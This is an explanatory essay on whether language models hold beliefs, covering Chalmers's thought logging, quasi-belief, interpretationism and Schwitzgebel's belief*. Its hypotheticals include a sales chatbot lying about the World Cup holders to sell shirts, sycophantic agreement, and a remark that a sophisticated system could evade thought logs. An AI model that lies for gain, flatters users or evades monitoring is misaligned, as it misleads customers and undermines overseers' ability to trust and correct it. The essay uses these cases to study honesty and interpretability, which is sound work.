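# Do Language Models Have Beliefs, and How Can Research Test for Them?

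## What belief is and what a language model is

Large language models are the computer systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Users and many of the engineers who build these models readily say that a model "thinks" or "knows" something. Whether such statements are ever literally true is a question in the philosophy of mind, and researchers have begun to look for ways to test it. To follow the argument, a reader needs to know what philosophers mean by belief and what happens inside a language model when it produces a sentence.

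### Belief

Philosophers use "belief" to mean taking something to be true. Maria can believe that the restaurant on the corner is open without being certain of it or caring much about it, but if she is hungry, she will probably walk there. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, beliefs are commonly thought to share this link to action, in that believing a claim typically disposes a person to act as if it were true.

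Maria believes that the restaurant is open. The content of her belief is a proposition, which can be true or false and can be expressed equally well in English or French. Belief is one attitude she might take towards it. She might instead hope that the restaurant is open, doubt it, or suppose it while planning her evening. Philosophers call believing, hoping, doubting and supposing propositional attitudes. Belief differs from desire in how it can go wrong (*Belief*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006). If the restaurant is shut, Maria's belief is mistaken, but a wish for it to be open would not be.

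Belief also comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief from 0, certainty that a proposition is false, to 1, certainty that it is true. If Maria thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed, her credence that it is open is 0.75. On the standard account, she should pay at most 75 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed. How credence relates to plain belief is less clear. Someone with a ticket in a large, fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still consider the question open, yet believe outright other things she is less sure of.

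Maria has believed for years that the restaurant opens on Mondays. She believes it even while she is asleep or doing her taxes, so it is a dispositional belief, one she holds whether or not she is using it. When a friend asks on a Monday evening where they might eat, she makes an occurrent judgement: the thought comes to mind, and she judges that the restaurant is open. Dispositional beliefs and occurrent judgements usually agree, but *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2008) argues that they can differ, using the case of people who sincerely say that the races are equal but often act otherwise. Similarly, Maria may read a notice that the restaurant now closes on Mondays, sincerely tell her friend so, and still go there the next Monday.

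Maria also believes, in some sense, that the restaurant is not under water, although she has never thought about it. Many philosophers count this as an implicit belief, one she can quickly derive from others she has stored. So we should not expect to find a separate entry in Maria's head, or in a machine, for each belief.

### How a language model produces text

Before a model can process a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple computing units with connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. As a text passes through the layers, the network computes temporary numbers called activations. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how this works in the transformer, the dominant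 design. Each token starts as a generic list of numbers, which each layer adjusts based on the other tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the numbers for "it" come to carry information about the class.

At the end the network gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary:

P(next token | all the tokens so far)

After "To be or not to", the network might give the token "be" the highest probability. A program then draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the resulting text as one path through a branching tree of possible continuations. Because the draw is usually random, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

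These are probabilities of words, not credences. Suppose a model gives "open" a probability of 0.3 after "The restaurant on the corner is". The remaining 0.7 may go mostly to "closed", or it may go to "small", "new" and "my favourite", which don't indicate whether the restaurant is open. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Keeling and Street that no one can reliably infer a model's credences from its word probabilities.

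In pre-training, developers feed the network text and code, often trillions of words, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting each next token. The result, called a base model, continues any text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on example requests with good responses, and then on rankings in which people favour its helpful, honest and harmless outputs.

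Developers also train the most advanced models to write out a reasoning trace before they answer, which helps with hard problems. A sentence in a trace is weak evidence that the model made the judgement it expresses, even though the trace looks like a record of thinking. This is because Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the soundness of a trace can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is right.

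Many models now also work as agents, with access to tools such as search engines and databases. The model outputs a request, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

### Where a belief would have to be

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) locates a neural network's dispositional beliefs, if it has any, in its weights, and any occurrent judgements in its activations. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next and exist while nobody is using the model, much as Maria's belief about Mondays lasts through the night. The network computes its activations for a particular text.

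The match is neat but incomplete. Suppose an agent searches the web and finds that the restaurant closed for good last month. The agent's weights do not change. The information is in the text of the conversation and in the activations the network computes from that text, and it is lost when the conversation ends unless some software saves it. Until then, the agent may plan around the closure as steadily as Maria would. A search for beliefs in the weights alone would therefore miss anything a system learned during the conversation.

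### Four questions that people run together

*A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a satirical dialogue by Jessica Hullman, shows how quickly a discussion of this subject can break down. A speaker mentions the "beliefs" of language models and the audience objects. She switches to "subjective distributions", then "belief-like representation", and finally "pseudo-probability vectors", but each new term draws a new complaint. One is that models experience nothing, and another is that their numbers may not behave like real probabilities. These are separate objections, so answering one does not answer the other.

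The first question is whether a model *says* something, since asserting a sentence takes more than producing the words. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a puzzle by the philosopher G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, yet no one can sensibly assert it, because asserting the first half presents the speaker as believing it. Someone who reads the first half aloud from a worksheet doesn't present themselves as believing it.

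Zheng and colleagues gave twelve models sentences of this type, in a story about a speaker called Robin, and asked whether what Robin said made sense. The share of "yes" answers was higher when Robin was reading aloud than when Robin was asserting the sentence, by an average of 53 percentage points for models that reasoned before answering and 40 for models that did not. For an ordinary coherent sentence, the differences were only 6 and 15 points respectively. So the models' answers depend on whether Robin asserts the sentence or reads it aloud. But the reasoning traces suggest that the models apply a learned rule about Moore's paradox without working out what Robin must believe. Judging Robin's assertions is also different from making one, so these results don't show whether a chatbot has asserted anything when it outputs "The restaurant is open".

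Something can *hold information* without believing it. A card in a restaurant's window holds the information that the kitchen opens at noon, but no one thinks the card believes it. Similarly, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier, to read a fact from a language model's activations, but the model may not use that fact to produce its output.

Philosophers disagree about what turns information into something a model *believes*, and in the meantime researchers who want to measure belief use working definitions. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) defines a model's belief as its answer to a factual question when nothing pressures it to deceive, provided the answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France should name Paris when asked, and should also tell a traveller who wants to get to the French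 capital to go to Paris. The paper leaves open whether this is belief in the human sense. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) similarly treats the usefulness of the concept as something to test.

Whether a model is *conscious* of what it believes is a further question. Maria still has her belief about Mondays in dreamless sleep, so believing something does not require consciously thinking of it. Some philosophers tie belief to experience more loosely. For Smithies, to believe something is to feel conviction or be disposed to feel it, and on that view a system that cannot feel anything cannot believe anything. Accounts that define belief by outward behaviour or by internal representation do not require a believer to be able to feel.

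### One false answer, four explanations

Shanahan and colleagues discuss a chatbot whose training ended before Argentina won the men's football World Cup in December 2022. Suppose someone asks such a chatbot in 2023 which country holds the cup, and it answers "France", the 2018 winner. The chatbot could have produced that answer in several ways.

The model may have no answer stored in its weights. In that case it names a plausible country, and on the next run it might name a different one, such as Germany. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) hypothesizes that when a commonly used model gets a general-knowledge question wrong, it is more likely to be making something up than to have learned a false belief.

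The model may instead have a false belief. Newspapers called France the world champions for four years, and training on those texts shaped the model's weights accordingly. If so, it would give the same answer however the question was phrased, and would rely on that answer in other tasks, such as listing France as the holders in a tournament guide.

The model may also give the answer as part of a role. If the user has asked for a story set in 2019, "France" is correct for the character and is almost no evidence of what the model itself holds true about 2022. Shanahan and colleagues apply this reading even when there is no story. On their account, the chatbot is playing a helpful, knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018, and its answer only resembles an honest mistake.

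A lie requires a different model, one that learned in training that Argentina won. Suppose a shop uses this model to sell surplus France shirts, and a customer asks whether these are the champions' colours. The model names France as the champions to make the sale, though it would name Argentina if it had no shirts to sell.

To prevent the false answer, a developer has to know which of these cases applies. Newer training data might correct the ignorance or the false belief, but it would not stop the lie. The usual definitions reflect this difference. Ren and colleagues define lying as stating something that differs from what one believes, with the intent that the hearer accept it as true, and being inaccurate as believing something false. *Representation Engineering* (2023) similarly defines a truthful model as one that avoids asserting falsehoods, and an honest model as one that asserts what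 it thinks is true, even when it is wrong.

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, raises the same difficulty. If a user insists that France are still champions and the chatbot agrees, it may be flattering him while believing otherwise, or he may have changed its belief. Ren and colleagues exclude claims of "new evidence" from their tests for lying because such claims may change what the model believes.

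*Truthful AI* (2021) defines a lie without reference to belief, as any false statement that is strategically selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no effort to make it true. That definition would cover the shirt-seller without our having to find out what it believes. But the paper defines an honest system as one that avoids asserting anything it does not believe, so judging a system's honesty still requires knowing what it believes.

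### The competing positions

Philosophers and AI researchers have given very different answers to the question whether language models believe anything:

- Eliminativists think that nobody believes anything, humans included, because everyday psychology is a false theory that science will replace.
- Sceptics about language models in particular regard talk of their beliefs as a category error that comes from treating machines as people.
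- Fictionalists allow that it can be useful to pretend that models have beliefs, so long as everyone remembers the pretence.
- On the role-play view of Shanahan and colleagues, a chatbot plays characters who appear to have beliefs, and the underlying model has none.
- Dispositionalists identify believing something with being disposed to act, and on some versions to think and feel, as though it were true.
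- Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour as roughly rational.
- Representationalists require an internal state that stands for the proposition and plays the right part in reasoning and action.
- Chalmers proposes to look for generalized propositional attitudes, belief-like and goal-like states that a system could have without having a mind.

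## Chalmers's case for asking what models believe

The last of those positions comes from a rough draft that Chalmers wrote in January 2025. The draft is about interpretability, which means explaining what an AI system is doing in terms a human can understand. Some interpretability research looks for the concepts a network uses. Chalmers wants researchers to look for propositional attitudes as well, and he calls this propositional interpretability. He claims that attitudes of some kind belong in a good explanation of an AI system, and that researchers can make progress in finding them. He does not try to prove that any language model has beliefs.

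### Why concepts are not enough

To tell what a network is representing, researchers need to know how its active concepts combine as well as which concepts are active. If *kill* and *humans* are both active, the network could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Similarly, if *customer*, *restaurant* and *owe* are active, it could be representing that the customer owes the restaurant money or that the restaurant owes the customer money.

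Researchers who know which proposition a system represents may still not know its attitude toward that proposition. A system that believes a war has broken out may warn people, while one that has war as a goal may try to start one. A system might also just suppose that there is a war to work out what would follow. Chalmers gives a similar example about lending. A system may believe that banks often refuse loans to members of some group, which may be true and worth knowing, or it may have refusing them as a goal. An auditor who found only the proposition could not tell whether the system was well informed or discriminatory.

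The main argument builds on these cases. We explain what people do, such as Maria's walk to the restaurant, by what they want and believe. AI systems act too, and people already describe them in similar terms, using "goals" for desires, "models" for beliefs and "probabilities" for credences. An explanation without any of these would miss the difference between the system that reports a war and the one that starts it. Tsvetkov likewise argues in *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?* that attitudes explain a network more fully than a list of its concepts does.

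The examples show that we need to distinguish a system's goals from its beliefs if it has both, but not that a particular language model has either. A model might contain a state that carries the proposition "there is a war" without that state functioning as a belief or a goal. Only evidence about the model could rule this out, and the rest of the draft is largely about how to gather it.

### Working out Karl's beliefs

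Philosophers were working on the human version of this task long before language models existed. In 1974 David Lewis posed the problem of working out what a man called Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean, starting with no knowledge of his mind but with every useful fact about him as a physical system. Lewis was replying to Donald Davidson, who had set a stricter version the year before, in which the interpreter may use only behaviour.

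Chalmers proposes a version for machines, which he calls computational interpretation. The task is to work out a system's propositional attitudes from the computational facts about it and any relevant facts about its surroundings. For a neural network, the computational facts are its structure, weights and activations, its inputs and outputs, and its history.

Lewis did not regard his problem as a real-life task, since nobody has that kind of knowledge of a human brain. It is closer to a real-life task for a neural network, because the engineers who run the network can record every weight and activation, and can run it again on a different input to see what it would have done. Outsiders have less information. Chalmers, for example, can only estimate how many numbers Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet computes for each token at a given layer, because the exact figure is proprietary.

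Even full records are of little use to someone who doesn't know what to look for in them. Here Chalmers turns to psychosemantics, the study of what gives mental states their content. Most of its theories rely on one or both of two ideas:

- *Information*: a state represents what it reliably goes along with. Some neurons fire when there is an edge at a certain angle in view, so they represent edges at that angle.
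- *Use*: a state represents what it directs later processing and behaviour towards. If strengthening a pattern of activity makes a system seek out cats, that is some evidence that the pattern represents cats.

Information-based accounts seem to work well for perception and less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use-based accounts handle abstract concepts better but often leave several interpretations open. Theorists increasingly combine the two.

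Someone with a complete theory of this kind and all the computational facts should be able to determine a system's attitudes. Chalmers concedes that no complete theory exists and that there may never be one. He also mentions the halting problem, which is that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. If a system's attitudes sometimes depended on whether a program stops, an interpreter could not always determine them. But he thinks that partial theories covering certain systems or attitudes are probably within reach, and that work on AI may help philosophers improve them.

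### Thought logging

The concrete challenge he sets is to build a thought-logging system. This would be a second system that takes the computational facts about an AI as input and produces a running list of the AI's attitudes. For a program that plays chess, part of the log might look like this:

- Goal: win the game.
- Judgement, with credence 0.8: moving the queen to f8 will win.
- Goal: move the queen to f8.
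- Action: queen to f8.

A reader of this log can see that the program moved its queen because it was trying to win and judged that the move would do it. A printout of activations would not show her this. To be useful, the log would also need to include the alternatives that the program considered. If the program also had a credence of 0.9 that a rook move would win, these four lines would not explain why it moved the queen instead.

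More than one log may also fit the same program. We could explain the queen move by a desire to win and a judgement that the move wins, or by a desire to lose and a judgement that the move loses. Watching more games would not show which explanation is right, because a program that wants to lose and is wrong about every move plays exactly like one that wants to win and is right. To choose between the explanations, an interpreter needs either evidence from inside the program or a further principle, such as that a system's judgements about its own speciality are mostly true. If several logs still fitted, Lewis's kind of problem would have no single solution.

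A complete log may be impossible in any case. A system that believes that the restaurant is open arguably also believes, dispositionally, that the restaurant is open or the moon is made of cheese, and any other claim could replace the one about the moon. Chalmers suggests that the log could record only occurrent judgements, only the most significant attitudes, or only those that match a search. But a log of occurrent judgements would miss beliefs that the system has but is not using at the time, and these may be the ones a safety auditor most wants to know about. A search would find them only if the auditor knew to search for them.

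Chalmers borrows the format of a log entry from Lewis. Each entry gives the attitude, its degree, the time and a sentence that expresses the proposition. He adds that some of a machine's propositions may have no equivalent in any human language, so a log might need new notation for them.

He would also like logs to show where attitudes come from. *Reason logging* would link an attitude to the earlier ones that played a substantial part in forming it. In the chess log, it would link the goal of moving the queen to the goal of winning and the judgement about f8. *Mechanism logging* would record which internal mechanisms were responsible for each attitude. A reasoning trace cannot replace such a log, because it is unreliable and, as Chalmers points out, likely to leave a lot out. He knows of no broad and reliable technique for thought logging yet and expects the work to take decades. He also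 does not think that a log would make an AI system safe, since a sophisticated system could find ways to evade it.

### Attitudes without a mind

Some philosophers would object that beliefs are mental states and AI systems have no minds. Others might say that belief requires consciousness, understanding or free will, which AI systems lack. Chalmers has two ways to proceed.

One approach is to define attitudes so that having them does not require a mind. A thermostat may not believe anything in the ordinary sense, but it plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal, and the gap between the two explains why it turns on the heating. Chalmers calls states like these generalized propositional attitudes. He also includes attitudes whose objects are not structured like sentences, such as a mouse's map-like representation of the places around it, which can be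 right or wrong. Schwitzgebel's belief*, a version of belief that does not imply consciousness, serves a similar purpose.

With this vocabulary, an engineer can investigate what a model takes to be true without first settling whether it has a mind. But we learn little from finding that a model has generalized attitudes, since a thermostat has them too. We would want to know which ones it has and what they explain. Chalmers admits that precisely defining the conditions for each attitude will take work.

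The other way is to use interpretability to help answer the question about minds. Chalmers expects the dispute to be partly about words, because he thinks "belief" has several meanings, which he labels belief1, belief2 and so on. For example, belief1 might be a disposition to act and reason as though something were true, and belief2 might also require a disposition to feel convinced of it, as Smithies holds. Two philosophers could agree that a booking agent has the first and lacks the second, and still argue about whether it "really" believes that the restaurant is open. No discovery about the agent would settle that argument, but they could test whether the agent is disposed to act and reason as though the restaurant were open.

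### Quasi-belief

Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, a paper from later in 2025, introduces another term that avoids the dispute. A system has a quasi-belief that *p* if we can interpret its behaviour, under an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes *p*. Quasi-desires work the same way. Interpretationists offer the same definition as a theory of belief itself, but Chalmers uses it only to define his new term, since most philosophers think that belief takes more than the right behaviour.

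A quasi-belief can still help explain what a model does. If a model quasi-desires to be as helpful as it can, and quasi-believes that a certain solution would be the most helpful, then other things being equal it will give that solution. Having quasi-beliefs does not rule out having real beliefs. The abstract of a lecture by Chalmers describes models as "at least" quasi-agents, which leaves that possibility open. The claim that models have *only* quasi-beliefs needs a separate argument.

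A quasi-belief depends only on a system's behaviour, whereas a thought log can use what happens inside the system. The choice of which behaviour to interpret therefore matters a great deal. If we consider only the conversation in which the chatbot lies about the World Cup to sell France shirts, we can easily interpret it as believing that France are the champions. But if we consider all its conversations, including those where it has no shirts to sell, the better interpretation is that it believes Argentina won and wants to make sales. An "appropriate" scheme would presumably have to consider all the conversations.

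Chalmers acknowledges that even simple machines can have quasi-beliefs. A Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, can have one if it carries a map, because it behaves as though it believed that the apartment has a certain layout and wanted to cover the floor. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that we learn little about language models from a term this broad. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, would quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, but ELIZA and a current model seem to Congdon to differ in kind. On this view, philosophers must eventually find out whether a model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs.

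The concept of quasi-belief cannot settle that question, and Chalmers did not design it to. A Roomba and a language model can both have quasi-beliefs and still differ greatly. From the Roomba's quasi-belief about the apartment, we can predict where it will drive and little else. If a model quasi-believes that a restaurant has closed, we can expect it to say so when asked and to leave the restaurant out of an itinerary. We learn more by attributing a quasi-belief when it helps us predict more kinds of behaviour.

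Congdon also argues that quasi-beliefs are too unstable to be of much use. If a user tells a model to play a villain, its quasi-beliefs flip, and a state that one prompt can reverse looks more like a prediction about a character than a psychological state. Chalmers addresses the general worry about unstable behaviour in his paper, where he says that interpretation needs only a core of consistency and that a model lacks a quasi-belief where it is inconsistent. In his experience, current models are consistent enough to have many quasi-beliefs. Congdon accepts that some preferences persist across a model's conversations, such as the Claude models' support for animal welfare, but considers them rare. The two disagree about how much of a model's behaviour stays the same across prompts, which researchers can measure.

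### Are attitudes the right way to explain a machine?

Someone could accept these definitions and still doubt that belief and desire are good tools for explaining AI. The philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland have long complained that they are crude notions from everyday psychology. They may fit AI systems even worse than they fit people, since the systems are so different from us. Chalmers is prepared to replace them with more precise categories, but he thinks any good explanation will need something close to goals and models of the world. He also expects AI systems to obey some version of a principle from human psychology, that a system will do what it believes will bring about what it desires. He regards this as part of what it is to believe and desire. If so, a machine that never followed the principle would have no beliefs or desires at all.

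Everyday psychology could be useful for predicting a language model without describing the model itself. *Fictionalism about Personas* (2026) accepts that it is an effective tool for prediction, but holds that the beliefs and desires belong to a fictional character that the model generates. Readers can similarly predict what Sherlock Holmes will do, although he does not exist. Chalmers's thermostat, however, has its goal whether or not anyone tells a story about it. To show that a language model has beliefs and desires in the same way, researchers would need more evidence than that its answers are easy to predict.

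Chalmers thinks that one event can have several good explanations, and that attitudes are useful for some purposes and algorithms for others. He accepts that someone with all the weights and inputs could in principle calculate what a model will do without mentioning a belief, and that an algorithmic explanation will often predict better. But people would find that explanation very hard to follow, and they would not learn the system's reasons from it. It could also miss what different systems have in common. Two chess programs may share no code and yet both give up a pawn to save a queen, because both are trying to win.

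But a list of beliefs sometimes leaves out something that matters for prediction. Imagine two booking agents that both believe that a restaurant is open on Mondays, and that the restaurant or the bakery next door is open on Mondays. The first agent stores only the fact about the restaurant and derives the other claim when needed, while the second stores the two claims separately. Logs of their beliefs would be identical. Suppose an engineer edits the stored fact about the restaurant in each agent, so that both take it to be closed on Mondays. If a customer then asks whether either place is open on Mondays, the first agent no longer has a reason to say yes, but the second may still say it.

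Predicting how a system will behave after an edit requires the more ambitious mechanism logging, which would show the difference because it records how each agent arrives at the claim. A simple list of attitudes, like the chess log, leaves this out. Two people can also share a belief that one remembers and the other has to work out, and a correction may affect them differently. We still explain what they do by what they believe, and look more closely when the difference matters.

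### When the answer lies outside the system

What a system believes may depend partly on facts outside it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam (1975) imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that water is replaced by a different substance, XYZ, that looks and behaves the same. When Maria, on Earth, says "water", she refers to H₂O, but when her twin on Twin Earth says it, she refers to XYZ. So Maria believes that there is water in the ocean and her twin does not, even though they think and speak in the same way. If this view, known as externalism, is right, then no one can work out all of a model's beliefs from its weights and activations alone.

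Computational interpretation allows for this by including relevant facts about the environment. Where those facts are hard to get, Chalmers suggests that a log could record only narrow content, which depends only on what is inside the system. For example, Maria and her twin both believe that the clear liquid around here is good to drink, and this is enough to predict that each will fill a glass when she is thirsty.

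Narrow content is less useful for finding out whether a belief is true. Two copies of a booking agent, one in Leeds and one in Leicester, might be in the same internal state, which represents the restaurant on the nearest corner as open. If the Leeds restaurant is open but the Leicester restaurant has closed, only the Leeds agent is right. An auditor could predict from the log that both agents will try to book, but she would have to check the restaurants to find the mistake.

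Chalmers also considers that belief may depend on details of human psychology that scientists have yet to discover. An AI system might then lack beliefs just because it works differently from a brain. He doubts that the ordinary word "belief" is so restrictive, since it would then exclude Martians who seemed to believe things just as we do. If it is, he would use the notion of generalized attitudes instead, which machines can have as well as people.

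### Belief or acceptance?

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers cannot identify a model's attitudes without observing how it behaves in many contexts. The usual approach, as they describe it, is to pick out an internal state and conclude that it is a belief if it has the features typical of belief. But other states, such as acceptance, may have those features too. To accept a proposition, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while she prepares his defence, but privately think that he is guilty.

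According to Friedman and Duede, beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance changes with the practical stakes. They doubt that current probes are fine-grained enough to distinguish the two. Suppose a probe decodes "the restaurant is open" from a booking agent's activations, and the agent sends two people there. An experimenter could test whether the agent believes this or merely accepts it by raising the stakes to a party of forty and checking whether it still goes ahead.

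This test would not be decisive. An agent that believes the restaurant is open, with a credence of 0.9, might sensibly phone ahead for a party of forty but not for a party of two. The experimenter would also need to measure the agent's credence in both cases. If it stays at 0.9 and only the decision to phone changes, the agent's caution is not evidence that it lacks the belief.

Friedman and Duede cite a precedent from neuroscience, drawn from a 2017 article by Krakauer and colleagues. When some electric fish meet, they adjust their electric fields to avoid interfering with each other. Scientists had studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. By watching fish catch prey, they learned that signals across the whole body mostly come from other fish, whereas prey produces signals over a narrow area. They then tried narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism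 they would otherwise have missed.

Chalmers can accept much of this. He counts a system's inputs and outputs among the computational facts, and he points out that researchers can learn what an AI system would do under different conditions. A thought-logging system could therefore use the booking experiment. Friedman and Duede think propositional interpretability is worth pursuing, but they expect work on internal mechanisms to provide only part of the explanation, and not the largest part.

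They differ more over whether researchers need to attribute attitudes to models at all. Friedman and Duede think scientists can address many pressing questions, such as when to trust a model, by studying what it does across a wide range of conversations, and can largely set aside whether it has mental states. This works best when the tests resemble the situations in which the model will later be used. But no one can test a model in every situation before releasing it, and the tests may leave out a war. To predict what the model would do then, it would help to know whether it regards the war as a fact or as a goal.

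## The view that belief is a pattern in behaviour

Friedman and Duede want researchers to start from behaviour because they distrust the tools for looking inside a model. Some philosophers go further and think that believing something consists in acting, and being disposed to act, as a believer would. If they are right, researchers could show that a model has a belief without examining its activations.

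We attribute beliefs to each other in much the same way. Maria's friends have never seen her brain, but they know she believes the restaurant is open because she says so, walks there when she is hungry and looks surprised to find the door locked. If a surgeon discovered that her brain was wired unlike anyone else's, her friends would not conclude that she had never believed it.

### Interpreting a stranger

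In 1973 Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could understand a speaker whose language she does not know, a task he called radical interpretation. His example is Kurt, who says "Es regnet" when it is raining near him. The interpreter can tell that Kurt takes the sentence to be true, but she can't work out what he believes without knowing what the sentence means, or what it means without knowing what he believes. It could mean that the sun is shining, in which case Kurt is wrong about the weather.

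Davidson's solution is the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that Kurt is mostly right about his surroundings and reasonably consistent. She notices that he accepts the sentence in the rain and rejects it in sunshine, and concludes that the sentence means "It is raining." Davidson thought interpretation required this charity, because if every translation made a creature's remarks mostly false and contradictory, we would have no reason to think that it was saying or believing anything.

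Daniel Dennett turned a similar idea into a method of prediction, the intentional stance. *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* (DeVita, 2026) quotes his description of the method. You treat the system as a rational agent, work out what beliefs and goals it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and then predict that it will do whatever would further those goals if those beliefs were true. Someone playing against a chess computer cannot trace its calculations, but she can predict that it will take a queen she leaves undefended. Dennett counts a system as a believer if we can reliably predict its behaviour in this way.

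### Goldstein and Lederman's condition

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) apply this approach to ChatGPT. On their view, as Smolin and Wilder quote it, a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has those beliefs and desires predicts its actions well enough.

The word "rational" excludes things like a falling stone, which anyone can predict, but not by working out what it would be sensible for the stone to do. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, makes the general point that a system can be perfectly predictable and have no beliefs. The words "sufficiently well" leave room for error, which is necessary because people are not fully rational either. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe accuracy, power and tractability as the criteria for a successful interpretation, which means roughly that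 it should predict correctly, predict a lot, and be simple enough to use. Goldstein and Lederman apply the condition to single conversations because they think a whole model behaves too variably across conversations to meet it.

The condition does not refer to consciousness or to any internal state. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that for an interpretationist the relevant patterns are in a system's behaviour as a whole, so there need not be a particular neuron or group of neurons for each belief.

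In a comment on the blog pauldfr, Goldstein rejects the objection that such a system only acts *as if* it had beliefs. Tectonic plates, Goldstein argues, exist if and only if they are part of the best theory of the geological data, and nobody calls them "as if" objects. The data for psychology is behaviour, so beliefs exist if they are part of the best theory of behaviour. The blog's author replies that we accept plates because they are the best explanation of what causes the phenomena. It is less obvious that a pattern in behaviour can cause that behaviour. An interpretationist could answer that some explanations don't name a separate cause. For example, we say that a glass broke because it was fragile, even though fragility is just a disposition to break.

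Millière and Buckner describe another argument from behaviour, by Cappelen and Dever. We reliably recognise when a person has answered a question, and the same practice leads us to say that a chatbot has answered one. Answering a question requires some beliefs and intentions, so if we are justified in saying that the chatbot answers, we are also justified in attributing them to the chatbot. A sceptic would dispute the first step, because people also say that a calculator gives the answer to a sum, and few of them mean that it has intentions.

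### Belief as something like a personality trait

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel defends a broader version of the view. A superficialist about some property thinks readily observable facts settle whether something has it. Personality traits are a plausible case. An extravert is someone disposed to act, think and feel as extraverts do, whatever is going on in their neurons. Schwitzgebel thinks belief is similar.

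His example is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone who believes this will tend to say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them and think less of the taste of a friend who wears them. These tendencies hold only when other things are equal. The believer might say nothing to a sensitive friend, or even wear a pair to put off an unwanted suitor.

Feeling revolted is on this list because Schwitzgebel counts conscious experience as part of the surface. He also includes dispositions to draw conclusions and form intentions, provided we can ultimately explain them in terms of behaviour and experience. He excludes brain states and low-level architecture. He classifies Davidson and Dennett as superficialists too, but for them only behaviour and surroundings count.

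Schwitzgebel argues that we need this concept of belief. We want to know what a friend believes about dungarees so that we know what to buy her and what she privately thinks of our clothes. Suppose we used "believe" only for people with normal brains, and "schmelieve" for people with the same dispositions but very different brains. We would soon want a third word for what both groups share, if only because we rarely know what kind of brain a new acquaintance has. We would use that word in most of the cases where we now use "believe".

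The argument is less persuasive for engineers, who can change what is inside a machine. The two booking agents in the previous section behaved alike until an engineer edited a stored fact, after which one of them could keep giving the old answer. Schwitzgebel accepts that we care about architecture when it affects the dispositions that interest us, and engineers will often find that it does.

### Belief without the experience

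Schwitzgebel counts experience as part of belief, so he thinks that a system with no experiences could be at best an in-between case of a believer. He also expects experts to disagree about machine consciousness for a long time. In the meantime, people will need some way to talk about what machines will do, so he introduces belief\*, which leaves out experience and keeps the dispositions to behave and to draw conclusions.

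He gives five rough conditions for a language model to have a belief\*. To see how they work, imagine a current model that plans routes for a delivery company. It has read a council notice that the bridge into town is closed for repairs. It believes\* this if it meets the following conditions:

- When someone asks about the bridge, however they phrase the question, it consistently answers that the bridge is closed.
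- It often mentions the closure where it is relevant, for example when a customer asks why a parcel is late.
- It rarely denies the closure, claims not to know about it, or denies something that obviously follows from it.
- It usually draws conclusions that matter to its task. If the detour means that a van will miss its nine o'clock slot at the depot, it says so or takes this into account later.
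- It keeps these dispositions unless it gets new evidence.

Suppose the model tells a driver that a bridge is closed and uses its mapping tool to give him a longer route. The driver replies that the bridge is open. If the model immediately agrees, that counts against its having believed\* the bridge was closed, since he has given no evidence. If it corrects him by pointing to the closure notice, and changes the route only when he sends a photograph of cars crossing, it has behaved as a believer would.

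On the views of Dennett and of Goldstein and Lederman, such a model believes that the bridge is closed, as long as this interpretation keeps predicting its behaviour. On Schwitzgebel's view, the model believes\* that the bridge is closed. Whether it also believes this, without the asterisk, depends on whether it has the right experiences, such as surprise at the photograph.

Real models may be less consistent than this imaginary one. In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He judged that the models of the time did not generally meet his conditions, although they did well on common knowledge such as the capital of France. That judgement no longer describes the best models, and Smolin and Wilder found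 in 2026 that more capable models behave more coherently. Schwitzgebel does not expect a sharp line between what a model believes\* and what it is merely inconsistent about. He recommends attributing a belief\* when doing so is good enough for the purpose at hand.

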